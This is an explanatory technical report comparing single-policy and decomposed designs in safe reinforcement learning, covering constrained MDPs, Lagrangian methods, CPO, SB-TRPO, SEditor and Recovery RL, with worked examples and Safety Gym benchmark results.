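# One policy or two in safe reinforcement learning: when separating task performance from safety helps

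## The problem and the two designs

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn a task by trial and error without causing harm, either while it learns or afterwards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent is trained only to maximise a number, the reward. A safe one must also avoid harm, and these two aims often conflict. For example, the shortest path to a goal may run through a place where the robot should not be. There are two broad ways to handle this conflict. In a single-policy design, one neural network learns from both the reward and the harm, and it alone chooses what the agent does. In a decomposed design, a task policy proposes an action, and a separate safety component edits, blocks or replaces it before the agent acts. Researchers disagree about which design earns more reward at a given level of harm, and about why.

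### Policies, rewards and critics

At each time step the agent observes a state (for a robot, perhaps its position, speed and distance to nearby objects) and picks an action, such as a torque for each wheel. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or, more often, to a probability distribution over actions. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. This report follows *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) in calling the reward for doing the task the utility reward, to distinguish it from any signal about harm.

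An action that earns nothing now may put the robot in a good position ten steps later, so immediate reward is a poor measure of an action's value. Most modern methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward. The state value V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy, with a discount factor γ making each later step count slightly less. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. After the agent moves from s to s′, an update called the Bellman backup pulls Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. Actor-critic methods train both networks together. The critic learns from recorded experience, and the policy (the actor) shifts towards actions with high estimated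 values.

The backup does not require r to be a reward. If r is replaced with a measure of harm, the same backup produces a safety critic, which estimates the harm that follows an action.

Learning by trial and error is itself dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training while people work nearby. Most researchers avoid the problem by training in simulators, where a collision hurts nobody. They can still count the collisions, both during training and with the finished policy.

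### The constrained Markov decision process

The obvious way to account for harm is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei instead propose to measure harm in a separate signal, the cost, and to put a limit on it. They give two reasons. First, a designer cannot work out before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not address harm during training, even if the final policy behaves well.

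The standard formalism for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Writing r_t for the utility reward at step t, c_t for the cost and π for the policy, the problem is:

maximise over π: E[Σ r_t], subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

E is the average over many episodes, and d is the budget, which a person chooses. A constrained MDP can have several costs, each with its own budget. Only some papers discount the sums.

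For example, suppose a delivery agent chooses between two routes. The risky route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and the safe route has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. The agent's average cost must not exceed a budget of 0.5. If it takes the risky route with probability q, its average reward is 4 + 6q and its average cost is q. Average reward increases with q, so the best permitted policy uses the whole budget, with q = 0.5 and an average reward of 7.

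To find such a policy without knowing the answer beforehand, many algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, as a price on cost. They look for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: E[Σ r_t] − λ(E[Σ c_t] − d)

OpenAI explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes the fine at the start. Constrained reinforcement learning fixes the acceptable collision rate and then raises the fine until the car meets it. In the delivery example, a fine of 5 makes the risky route worth 5 and the other route 4, so the agent always takes the risky route and exceeds the budget. At a fine of 7, the risky route is worth only 3, and the agent never takes it. The half-and-half policy is a best response only at a fine of exactly 6, where the routes tie and every other mixture is a best response too. The budget is therefore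 needed, along with the multiplier, to determine the right mixture.

A learning algorithm raises λ when the measured cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, so in the example λ hovers around 6 while the policy swings between too much risk and too little. Real tasks are smoother than this two-route example, but *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) still found that methods with a multiplier oscillated around the cost limit more visibly than constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which calculates the penalty afresh at every update. Adding a controller of the kind used to steady a thermostat reduced the swings.

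Even when cost is separate from reward, somebody still has to define harm by writing the cost function, and a bad cost function produces an unsafe agent. Critics of the approach say that it only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues accept that harm must still be specified, but reply that people can also learn cost functions from human data. They conjecture that these would transfer between jobs better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for striking a human applies to both jobs.

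### Budgets and prohibitions

The half-and-half policy incurs a cost on every second trip, but it satisfies the constrained MDP because the budget limits only the average cost per episode. The average also doesn't show how the harm is spread. Ninety-nine episodes with no cost followed by one with a cost of 50 come to the same 0.5 per episode. This may be fine if the cost stands for scuffed paint, but it is harder to accept if the cost stands for a crash.

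A prohibition requires the agent to avoid forbidden states with probability 1. In the delivery example, this leaves only the safe route, whose reward of 4 is 3 less than the reward under the budget of 0.5. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that truly safety-critical systems need the prohibition, because a constrained MDP can allow rare catastrophes on individual runs. The paper describes the prohibition as the limiting case of a constrained MDP in which the budget is exactly zero. This limit is awkward for a multiplier because cost is never negative, so the measured cost can't fall below the budget and λ can never decrease.

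Other formulations lie between the two. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven in common use, including a cap on the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per episode guarantees that the probability of an unsafe episode is at most 1%.

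*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this into a specific constraint. For an episode of T + 1 states and a tolerated failure probability δ, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total cost to be at most zero. Without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe states minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe states, and therefore the failure probability, is at most δ. A policy that fails very rarely but then stays in the unsafe region for a long time may satisfy the probability limit and still violate the cost limit. If the constraint allows an expected number of unsafe states of 1 or more, it no longer guarantees any limit on the failure probability.

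### Feasible states

By the time an agent is next to a forbidden state, it may be unable to avoid entering it. This problem can be harder to notice when the safety constraint is a budget rather than a prohibition.

Take a robot at position p that moves with speed v towards a wall at position 1, and suppose that its maximum braking is 1. Under full braking it travels a further v²/2 before it stops. It can avoid the wall exactly when

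p + v²/2 ≤ 1

At position 0.5 and speed 0.8, the sum is 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82, so the robot can stop before it reaches the wall. At position 0.7 and the same speed, the sum is 1.02. A collision sensor would still read zero, but the robot can no longer avoid hitting the wall.

A state is feasible if some sequence of actions from it avoids violation forever, and the maximal safe set is the set of all feasible states. It includes the state (0.5, 0.8) but not (0.7, 0.8). In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a two-sided version of the same problem as a test. The robot must keep its position between −1 and 1, with acceleration limited to 1 in either direction, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2, outside the permitted range. They drew starting positions and speeds at random between −1 and 1. Of the 4,096 evaluation episodes, 350 started in infeasible states, although none of those starts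 was itself a violation. That is about one in twelve, as the braking formula predicts.

The set also determines what the robot may do next. At (0.5, 0.8) it has 0.18 units of slack and may briefly speed up. On the edge of the set, where the sum is exactly 1, it must brake fully. Oh and colleagues define the safe actions in a state as those after which every possible next state is again in the maximal safe set. This turns a requirement about the whole future into a test of one action at a time, which a component that knows nothing about the task can apply. The hard part is knowing the set. School physics gives a formula for one robot and one wall, but Zhang and colleagues had none for a humanoid with 29 joints that had just been pushed, and could not say for certain which of their test episodes were hopeless from the start.

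Where no formula exists, a safety critic has to be used instead. It predicts future cost, so it can flag (0.7, 0.8) even though the immediate cost there is zero. But an ordinary critic predicts what will happen under the current policy, whereas feasibility depends on the best policy available. If the current policy never brakes, its critic will also predict a collision from (0.5, 0.8), wrongly suggesting that the state is infeasible.

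Outside the maximal safe set, no policy can satisfy a prohibition, so the designer must say what the agent should do instead. Zhang and colleagues have the agent minimize the worst harm. With full braking from (0.7, 0.8), the robot hits the wall at a speed of 0.2 instead of 0.8.

### Degrees of separation

Few constrained methods mix task and safety from end to end, although the name "single-policy design" suggests that they do. A designer can separate the signals, then the critics, then the policies, and finally control over the executed action, and can stop after any of these steps.

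Every method that works to a cost budget, including those with a single policy, tracks cost separately from reward. A pure penalty method gives the agent one number, reward minus weighted harm, but a method that adjusts a multiplier also needs the cost itself to compare with the budget.

A method can use one critic or two. As Wachi and colleagues point out, when reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of their weighted sum is the weighted sum of their values. In theory, one critic trained on the weighted sum should therefore agree with two critics combined afterwards. Two are more convenient in training because λ keeps changing. Each change makes a blended critic out of date, while separate critics need only a new weight. CPO treats cost as a limit on each update, so it needs a separate cost estimate. Methods that add a multiplier to a general-purpose algorithm such as proximal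 policy optimisation (PPO) usually keep a second value estimate for cost too. Reward-constrained policy optimisation, which Oh and colleagues class with the reward-penalty methods, instead adds the weighted cost to the reward as a penalty.

All of these are single-policy designs because, however many critics they use, the critics' estimates train one network, which chooses the action. That network receives one update to increase reward and another to reduce cost. If the two updates point in opposite directions, the result is a compromise weighted by λ.

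Separate policies remove that meeting point by training one network for utility reward and another for safety. The safety network can be an editor, as in SEditor, the method of Yu and colleagues, or a recovery policy that takes over when risk is too high, as in Recovery RL. The component that decides the executed action is not always a second policy. An engineer who knows the robot's dynamics can write a safety filter that contains no learned policy and sets the final action by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. Even when a second policy is trained, it may have no control over the finished robot. Zhang and colleagues train a backup policy to supply low-harm actions while the safety critic learns, but the finished robot does not run that policy and relies on a separate filter to decide the final action.

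The two designs differ less than their names suggest. Proponents of both usually accept separate signals for task performance and safety, and most accept separate critics. They disagree about whether to add a second component downstream of the critics, and whether it should be able to overrule the task policy.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence comes from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated environments built by Ray and colleagues, in which a robot crosses a cluttered floor to do a task. The robot can be Point, which turns and moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs and must first learn to walk. The tasks are to reach a goal, press the right button, or push a box to a target. The obstacles are hazards (circles on the floor that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called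 gremlins. The layout changes at random with each episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a path. The suite has eighteen environments with constraints, half of them densely cluttered, and nine without constraints.

In the experiments, a violation is any time step in which the robot has an unsafe interaction. Each violation has a cost of 1, regardless of what the robot hit or how many things it hit at once, and every other step has a cost of 0. Because the cost doesn't depend on severity, 25 steps of drifting through one hazard count the same as 25 separate collisions. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25, so a policy that commits a violation on one step in 40, on average, satisfies the constraint.

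Even that lenient limit reduced the early algorithms' returns. Averaged over the eighteen environments, PPO with a multiplier kept close to the limit but achieved only 24% of the return of PPO without constraints. CPO achieved 78% but removed only about two-fifths of the excess cost. PPO with a multiplier achieved no return with the Doggo robot. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand, used three random seeds per environment, and warn against reading the scores as the best these algorithms can do.

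Safety-Gymnasium, the successor by Ji and colleagues, rebuilds the old environments on maintained software and adds two robots, a racing car and an ant. Its new tasks include running in a circle between walls that the robot must not cross, and velocity tasks, in which the reward favours speed and the constraint limits it. Other tasks involve camera input, several agents or robotic hands. The accompanying library holds sixteen algorithms, and its comparisons keep the limit of 25. The amount of reward given up for safety varies a good deal with the task. On the velocity tasks, PPO with a multiplier cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%, and the constrained algorithms performed similarly. On the navigation tasks, which have random layouts, results fluctuated during training and the algorithms differed more.

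Papers that use these environments often change the limit, so readers need to check it before comparing scores. Yu and colleagues aim for one violation in 2,000 steps, fifty times stricter than the original limit. Zhang and colleagues measure the share of episodes with no violations. A policy that makes one brief contact in every episode would easily meet the original limit but score zero on their measure.

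## The case for a single policy

The solution to a constrained MDP is a single policy. A decomposed design cannot beat that optimum, because a task policy and a safety component together also form a policy. If the task policy proposes action a in state s and the safety component changes it to a′, the effect is the same as if one network had mapped s to a′. A single network can represent that mapping if it is large enough and receives the same information as both components. Training may still fail to find the right policy, even when the network can represent it.

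Proponents can also argue that a single policy makes better use of a cost budget that covers a whole episode. Suppose a robot has a budget of 25 and comes to two shortcuts. The first saves 5 seconds at a cost of 10, and the second saves 40 seconds at a cost of 20. The robot should take only the second. A safety component that applies the same cost limit to every manoeuvre cannot produce this behaviour. A limit of 15 allows only the first shortcut, and a limit of 20 allows both, for a total cost of 30. A policy trained on both task reward and cost can weigh the time each shortcut saves against its cost. If it treats one unit of cost as equivalent to between half a second and two seconds, it will take only the second shortcut. A safety component could apply the same trade-off, but it would have to know how much each shortcut helps with the task.

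The remaining advantages are practical. A design with a recovery policy needs a rule for when to switch policies, and the recovery policy has to handle whatever situation it starts from. Engineers must then test both models and how they interact. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that training a second model for performance after a first has learned safety complicates learning, so they train one network for both.

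### The Lagrangian update

Most single-policy methods train the network with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the states, actions, utility rewards and costs.
2. Estimate two advantages for each recorded action. The reward advantage, A_r, is how much more total reward follows this action than the policy's average action in that state. The cost advantage, A_c, is the same comparison for cost.
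3. Adjust the network so that actions with a high value of A_r − λA_c become more likely.
4. Compare the average episode cost, J_c, with the budget d, and update the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η is a step size that the designer chooses. Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2. When λ is 1, the combined advantage is 1, so training makes the action more likely. When λ exceeds 1.5, the combined advantage is negative, so training makes the action less likely. If the policy's average cost is 45, the budget is 25 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.2 per round. Starting from 1, it takes three rounds to pass 1.5, and until then training keeps reinforcing an action that should become rarer.

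The same delay occurs in the other direction. When the cost falls below the budget, λ is still high from earlier violations, so the policy stays too cautious until λ comes down. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) use the term "dual-lag effect" for both this excessive caution and the unsafe behaviour that occurs while λ is too small.

### Oscillation and conflicting gradients

The main objection to a single policy is that it can oscillate during this training process when the multiplier lags behind it. In the two-route example, a deterministic policy switches routes as λ passes 6.

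Increasing reward and reducing cost can also require conflicting changes to the network's parameters. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases some quantity fastest. If the reward gradient and the direction that reduces cost are more than 90° apart, a small step along either one makes the other objective worse. Averaging the two doesn't necessarily help, because the larger one can outweigh the other. For instance, if the reward gradient is (3, 0) and the cost-reducing direction is (−0.6, 0.8), their average is (1.2, 0.4), and a small step in that direction increases cost.

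*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by changing the two gradients when the angle between them exceeds 90°. It removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, then averages what is left. In the example, the resulting update is (0.96, 1.12), which increases reward and reduces cost.

Two older methods tackle the delay in the multiplier. PID Lagrangian control, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced in 2020, is the thermostat-style controller mentioned earlier. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the amount by which the measured cost exceeds the budget, a simple version sets

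λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·Σe + K_D·Δe)

The ordinary update has only the middle term, the sum of all past excesses. The first term responds to the present excess, and the last responds to how fast it is changing. With gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, a sudden jump in e from 0 to 20 adds only 0.2 to λ through the sum, but adds 2 through each of the other terms. The multiplier therefore rises at once, before violations accumulate.

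CPO, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, applies the cost limit directly at each update instead of using a slowly changing multiplier. It searches only policies close to the current one, because its estimates are unreliable further away. Among these, it looks for the one with the highest estimated reward that also satisfies the cost limit. If none satisfies the limit, it ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost most.

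Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) argue in *SB-TRPO* that this recovery step can trap CPO when the budget is zero. It drives the cost down by making the policy extremely cautious, for example by keeping the robot away from the part of the floor where the task is. To earn reward again, the robot would have to go back among the obstacles and make some mistakes while it learned to avoid them. CPO rules out any update predicted to raise the cost above zero, so the policy stays overly cautious. In videos of a task that rewards driving in a circle, the CPO robot moved back and forth near the centre, where it rarely broke a constraint and earned little reward.

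### Newer corrections to the update

CSPO keeps the multiplier but adds an immediate correction when the policy is over budget. If g is the excess cost, the effective weight on cost becomes

λ + α·max(0, g)/‖∇g‖²

where ‖∇g‖ measures how sharply the excess changes with the network's parameters, and α sets the strength of the correction. Like the proportional term in PID control, the correction depends on the present excess. It also takes account of steepness. Where a small parameter change has a large effect on cost, a strong correction would overshoot, so the extra weight is smaller. When the policy is within budget the correction disappears, and Belouadah and colleagues prove that it leaves the candidate solutions of the original problem unchanged (those that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for an optimum). They report faster recovery from violations and higher returns within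 the constraints than earlier multiplier and penalty methods on navigation and locomotion tasks. The correction addresses the lag, but the reward and cost gradients can still conflict.

Liu, Mohit and Easwaran (2026), in *CAPO*, try to handle both aims in a single gradient update. When the policy is over budget, their method takes a pure cost-reducing step, as CPO does in recovery. When it is within budget, the method predicts how a full reward step would change the cost, using the slope and the curvature of the cost function. With g_r as the reward gradient, g_c as the cost gradient and H as the matrix of the cost's second derivatives, the predicted change is

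g_c·g_r + ½ g_r·H·g_r

If this is zero or negative, the method takes the full step. If it is positive, the method multiplies the step by

k = −2(g_c·g_r)/(g_r·H·g_r)

capped at 1, so that the predicted change in cost is zero. This works when the reward step reduces cost at first but would increase it if the step were too long. For example, if g_c·g_r is −0.6 and g_r·H·g_r is 2, the full step would raise cost by 0.4, and shortening it to 0.6 of its length brings the change to zero.

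The formula works less well when the gradients conflict from the start. If g_c·g_r is +0.6 and the curvature term is again 2, k is −0.6. The update goes backwards along the reward gradient, which lowers reward and leaves the predicted cost unchanged. The experimental evidence is also thin, because the paper is a two-page student abstract that compares CAPO only with CPO, on one Safety Gym task in which a Point robot travels to a series of goals. With a cost limit of 25, CAPO exceeded the limit less often than CPO, which stayed above it even after training stabilised. But CPO earned more reward throughout, so the abstract's claim that CAPO improves both performance and safety does not hold against CPO.

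### Training one network for safety first

LexiSafe handles the conflict by ranking the aims. It is an offline method, so it learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and never acts during training. The recordings may include unsafe episodes.

In the first phase, the network learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that led to low cost. With the settings in the paper, an action's weight is e^(−A_c), where A_c is its cost advantage, so an advantage of 1 gives a weight of 0.37 and an advantage of −1 gives 2.7. In the second phase, the same network learns to favour actions that led to high reward, with weight e^(A_r − λA_c), where A_r is the reward advantage. The λ term is included because training on reward alone could erase what the network learned about safety, so LexiSafe still relies on a multiplier. In the published algorithm, the two phases alternate at every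 gradient step.

Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe on twelve simulated tasks and divided each cost by its limit, so that any value below 1 counts as safe. LexiSafe met the limit on all twelve, as did LSPC-O, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that uses separate models for safety and performance. On the five velocity tasks, LexiSafe averaged 0.79 for reward and 0.65 for cost, while LSPC-O averaged 0.77 and 0.15. On the other seven, LexiSafe averaged 0.61 and 0.50, while LSPC-O averaged 0.54 and 0.23.

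One network can therefore match a pair of models on reward, and in these tests it did slightly better. It also used more of the budget, so some of the extra reward may have come from taking more risk. That is sensible if any use within the limit is acceptable, but LSPC-O has the better record if every violation matters.

An experiment in a driving simulator also supports ordering the aims. Yang and colleagues gave the network separate costs for crashes and speeding, and trained it with each in turn as the first priority. In both orders, the network brought the first cost under control, then the second, and then increased reward. A network trained on a fixed weighted sum of reward and costs was not comparably safe, even when they raised the weight on crashes to 5,000. The comparison did not include a design with a separate safety component.

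The theory behind LexiSafe is weaker than the paper suggests. One theorem bounds the cost of the policy from the safety phase, and another bounds the reward lost by the policy from the reward phase, but neither bounds the cost of the final policy. Yang and colleagues assume that the network retains its safe behaviour while it learns to earn reward. Their experiments support this but don't prove it.

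### SB-TRPO

Kanwar and colleagues designed SB-TRPO for problems in which any violation is unacceptable. The name stands for safety-biased trust region policy optimisation, and the trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be reliable. At each update, the algorithm calculates two steps that stay within this region. The reward step, Δ_r, gives the largest predicted increase in reward, and the cost step, Δ_c, gives the largest predicted reduction in cost. The actual update is a mixture:

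Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c

The designer chooses a safety bias, β, between 0 and 1. The algorithm then uses the smallest μ for which the mixture achieves at least a fraction β of the cost reduction that Δ_c would achieve alone. If Δ_r changes the predicted cost by x and Δ_c reduces it by y, then

μ = (x + βy)/(x + y)

or zero if the reward step already reduces cost enough. Finally, the algorithm shortens the step if necessary, until the new policy is within the trust region and its estimated cost has not increased.

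In their main experiments, Kanwar and colleagues set β to 0.75. If the reward step has no effect on cost, x is 0 and μ, the weight on the cost step, is 0.75. The update then achieves three-quarters of the possible cost reduction and leaves a quarter of its weight for reward. Now suppose the reward step raises reward by 1 and cost by 0.6, while the cost step lowers cost by 1 and reward by 0.6. Then μ is about 0.84, and the combined update lowers cost by 0.75 but also lowers reward by 0.35. With β below 0.4, the update would have improved both. The conflict between reward and cost remains under SB-TRPO, and β determines how much reward can be lost to reduce cost. When β is 1, the method reduces to CPO.

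Kanwar and colleagues prove that, for a problem with finitely many states and actions and with exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value. If β is less than 1, the reward also converges to the best value that any policy with that cost can achieve. The practical algorithm has a more local guarantee that a small enough step reduces cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero, and does not reduce reward if the cost step is within 90° of the reward gradient. This guarantee assumes exact gradients, whereas a real learner estimates them from a limited number of episodes.

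Kanwar and colleagues used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the navigation tasks at their most cluttered level. They trained each method for 20 million steps with five random seeds, and gave the eleven competing methods a cost limit of zero. They measured the share of episodes without a violation and the "safe reward", the average reward when any episode with a violation counts as zero. Safe reward can be negative because the environment deducts reward when, for example, the robot moves away from its goal.

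| Task | SB-TRPO: safe reward, violation-free episodes | PPO with a multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | 0.33, 79% | −0.29, 59% | −1.2, 77% |
| Point Button | 0.9, 47% | 0.58, 18% | −2.4, 76% |
| Point Goal | 1.6, 68% | 1.3, 47% | −1.3, 86% |
| Car Push | 0.38, 71% | −0.13, 65% | −1.3, 93% |
| Car Goal | 1.4, 66% | 1.2, 45% | −0.73, 82% |
| Car Circle | 7.5, 99% | 7.5, 86% | 0.96, 99% |
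| Hopper Velocity | 860, 100% | 510, 58% | 880, 100% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48, 98% | 18, 57% | −3.8, 99% |

PPO with a multiplier often ended up with poor reward, poor safety or both. On Point Button, 82% of its episodes included a violation, and its average cost was 76. The multiplier approach still performed poorly with PID control in these tests, with negative safe reward on all five Push, Button and Goal tasks. CPO was safer than SB-TRPO on four of those five tasks, but its safe reward was negative on all of them. SB-TRPO was the only one of the three methods in the table with both a positive safe reward and at least 47% violation-free episodes on every task.

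On Hopper Velocity, CPO was as safe as SB-TRPO and earned slightly more. The zero limit also put the competing methods at a disadvantage, since a multiplier can never decrease under it. Kanwar and colleagues therefore retested four of them with a limit of 15. On Point Goal, a variant of CPO called C-TRPO improved its safe reward from −2.2 to 1.2, with no violations in 66% of episodes, which is close to SB-TRPO's result. But on Swimmer Velocity, the same limit led all four methods to commit violations in at least 99% of episodes. Part of SB-TRPO's advantage is that it needs no limit tuned to each task. PPO with a multiplier was not retested, so the zero limit may partly explain its collapse.

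No method was close to perfectly safe on the five Push, Button and Goal tasks. The highest share of episodes without a violation was 93%, achieved by CPO on Car Push, but its safe reward there was negative. On Point Button, no method exceeded 76%. SB-TRPO's average costs on Point Button, Point Goal and Car Goal were between 15 and 18, within Safety Gym's original budget of 25. However, about a third of its episodes on the two Goal tasks and just over half on Point Button included a violation.

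Kanwar and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to sparse feedback. In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so a near miss gives the learner the same cost signal as a wide detour. Better estimates of reward can make this problem worse. SB-TRPO normally works without critics, and adding them on Point Goal raised reward from 2.4 to 5.0 but also raised cost from 18 to 25. The researchers suggest that the reward critic learned accurately from frequent feedback while the cost critic had too few violations to learn from, which biased the updates towards risk.

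The newer methods address much of the objection about training. CSPO shortens the delay before a correction, LexiSafe prioritises safety without a second policy, and SB-TRPO can keep earning reward where CPO gets stuck. But they all improve average behaviour by changing how the network learns, and none of them checks individual actions after training. Kanwar and colleagues warn that their method is not sufficient for direct deployment in safety-critical settings.

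## The case for a separate safety component

A separate safety component can check every action even after training has ended. But Yu and colleagues argue for the design mainly on the grounds that a network with one objective has an easier learning problem than a network with two.

### Three arguments for the split

Safety often requires less foresight than the task does. A robot may need hundreds of steps to cross a room, but to avoid a pillar it only has to stop or turn in time. Yu and colleagues expect a safety component to learn faster than a task policy for this reason, if the two learn separately. A critic with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so a designer could shorten the safety critic's horizon by lowering its γ. In their Safety Gym experiments, however, Yu and colleagues use a γ of 0.99 for both critics, which gives each a horizon of about 100 steps. A single-policy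 method could also give its cost critic a lower γ, so the argument supports separate critics more directly than separate policies.

Correcting a robot's unsafe actions can also keep it exploring where penalizing them would discourage it. Suppose the goal lies behind a row of obstacles. A single policy that loses reward for every collision may learn to avoid the whole row before it finds the gap. With a safety editor, the task policy can keep proposing to drive forwards while the editor steers the robot around each obstacle. Once the robot is past the row, the task policy learns from the utility reward on the other side. This only works after the editor has learned to steer. Yu and colleagues train both networks from scratch, so the benefit depends on the editor learning quickly, as the first argument predicts it will.

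The third argument is that constraints matter in few states. When the robot is far from any obstacle, most actions that suit the task are also safe, and the editor should leave them unchanged. An editor that outputs a correction can do this by outputting zero, whereas one that outputs the whole action would need to learn to copy the task policy's proposal in every safe state.

### How SEditor chooses an action

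At each time step, SEditor works as follows:

1. The task policy observes the state s and proposes an action â, with no regard for cost.
2. The safety editor observes both s and â and outputs a correction Δa. Because it sees the proposal, it can correct a dangerous action and leave a safe one alone in the same state.
3. SEditor adds twice the correction to the proposal and clips the result to the permitted range:

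a = clip(â + 2Δa, −A, A)

4. The robot executes a, and SEditor stores the executed action with the resulting reward and cost for training.

Here A is the largest permitted size of each action component. Suppose A is 1 and the task policy proposes 0.9, which is nearly full speed ahead. A correction of 0 leaves the action at 0.9, a correction of −0.2 reduces it to 0.5, and a correction of −0.95 turns it into −1, which is full reverse. The factor of 2 lets the editor change any proposed action into any permitted one. Without it, the strongest correction would only bring 0.9 down to −0.1.

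Yu and colleagues checked whether most corrections are small by recording them over 100 episodes on each of two tasks. The corrections clustered around zero on Point Push, but at the extremes of −1 and 1 in a car race with obstacles on the track. Some of these large corrections may have had little effect, because a proposal of 1 plus a correction of 1 is clipped back to an action of 1. Still, the third argument seems to fit a robot on an open floor better than a car that must constantly steer around obstacles.

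### Two objectives and one multiplier

SEditor trains two critics on the executed actions. One estimates the future utility reward, Q(s, a), and the other the future cost, Q_c(s, a). The task policy learns to make proposals that lead to a high Q(s, a), where a is the action after editing. Cost does not appear in its objective. The editor learns to maximise

−d(a, â) − λQ_c(s, a)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier and d measures how much the edit hurts the task:

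d(a, â) = max(0, Q(s, â) − Q(s, a))

This is a hinge loss, which is zero on one side of a point and rises linearly on the other. If the proposal has a utility value of 10 and the edited action has a value of 8, the loss is 2. If the edited action has a value of 11, the loss is 0, the same as if the value had stayed at 10. Suppose the edit that reduces utility from 10 to 8 also reduces predicted cost from 2 to 0.5. The edit then gives a lower total loss than leaving the proposal alone if 1.5λ is greater than 2, so λ must exceed about 1.33.

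Earlier methods instead measured the distance between the two actions. Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference with moments from the car race. In one, the task policy steered left and the editor steered right to avoid an obstacle. The actions were far apart, but the critic predicted no loss of utility. In another, the car was at the edge of the track, where even a slight change in steering could make it miss the next reward. A penalty on distance would discourage the harmless edit around the obstacle more than a slight edit that risked missing a reward.

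SEditor only partly separates task performance from safety. When an edit lowers utility, the editor is in effect maximising Q(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a), because it cannot change the value of the original proposal. A single policy with a multiplier maximises the same weighted sum. SEditor therefore moves the conflict between reward and cost into the editor, which has the advantage of starting from an action that already suits the task.

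This arrangement also weakens the case for a single policy. In the earlier example of two shortcuts, SEditor's editor could choose correctly because the utility critic gives it an estimate of how much each shortcut helps with the task.

The multiplier now acts only on the editor. Yu and colleagues update it after each batch of experience, with a learning rate about 30 times that of the networks, so that repeated violations raise it quickly. The multiplier still lags behind the violations, and they report that the violation rate still sometimes oscillates around the target.

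### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, switch between two complete policies instead of adding a correction. A safety critic estimates the risk of the action that the task policy proposes. If the risk is no higher than a threshold, the robot executes the proposal. Otherwise a recovery policy takes over, with the sole aim of reducing risk. The critic learns from a version of the Bellman backup:

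Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ_risk·E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the robot is violating a constraint and 0 otherwise. Each episode ends at the first violation, so if γ_risk were 1, Q_risk would be the probability that a violation ever occurs. A lower γ_risk gives less weight to violations further in the future.

In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.8 and the threshold to 0.3. If a collision is certain in six steps, the risk is 0.8⁶, or 0.26, and the task policy keeps control. At five steps the risk is 0.33, and the recovery policy takes over. By the same calculation, the settings for the other tasks trigger the switch between two and eight steps before a certain collision. Recovery RL therefore builds in the short safety horizon that SEditor lacks. When the researchers raised γ_risk too far, high risk estimates covered so much of the map that safe states became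 hard to tell from unsafe ones.

The critic can't predict violations until it has examples of them, so Recovery RL starts with recorded data. For the navigation task, the researchers collected 8,000 steps by repeatedly steering the agent at the nearest obstacle, and 455 of those steps violated a constraint. For another task, in which a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it, they recorded 20,000 steps, including 363 violations. Recovery RL still did well on the block task with 1,000 recorded steps, but did significantly worse with fewer. Violations still occur with this approach, but people can produce some of them under supervision instead of leaving the robot to cause them by accident.

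After this pretraining, the critic and the recovery policy continue to learn while the task policy trains. The published algorithm updates the critic after every step, although Yu and colleagues describe it as fixed at this stage. On the block-lifting task, removing the later updates hurt performance much less than removing the pretraining.

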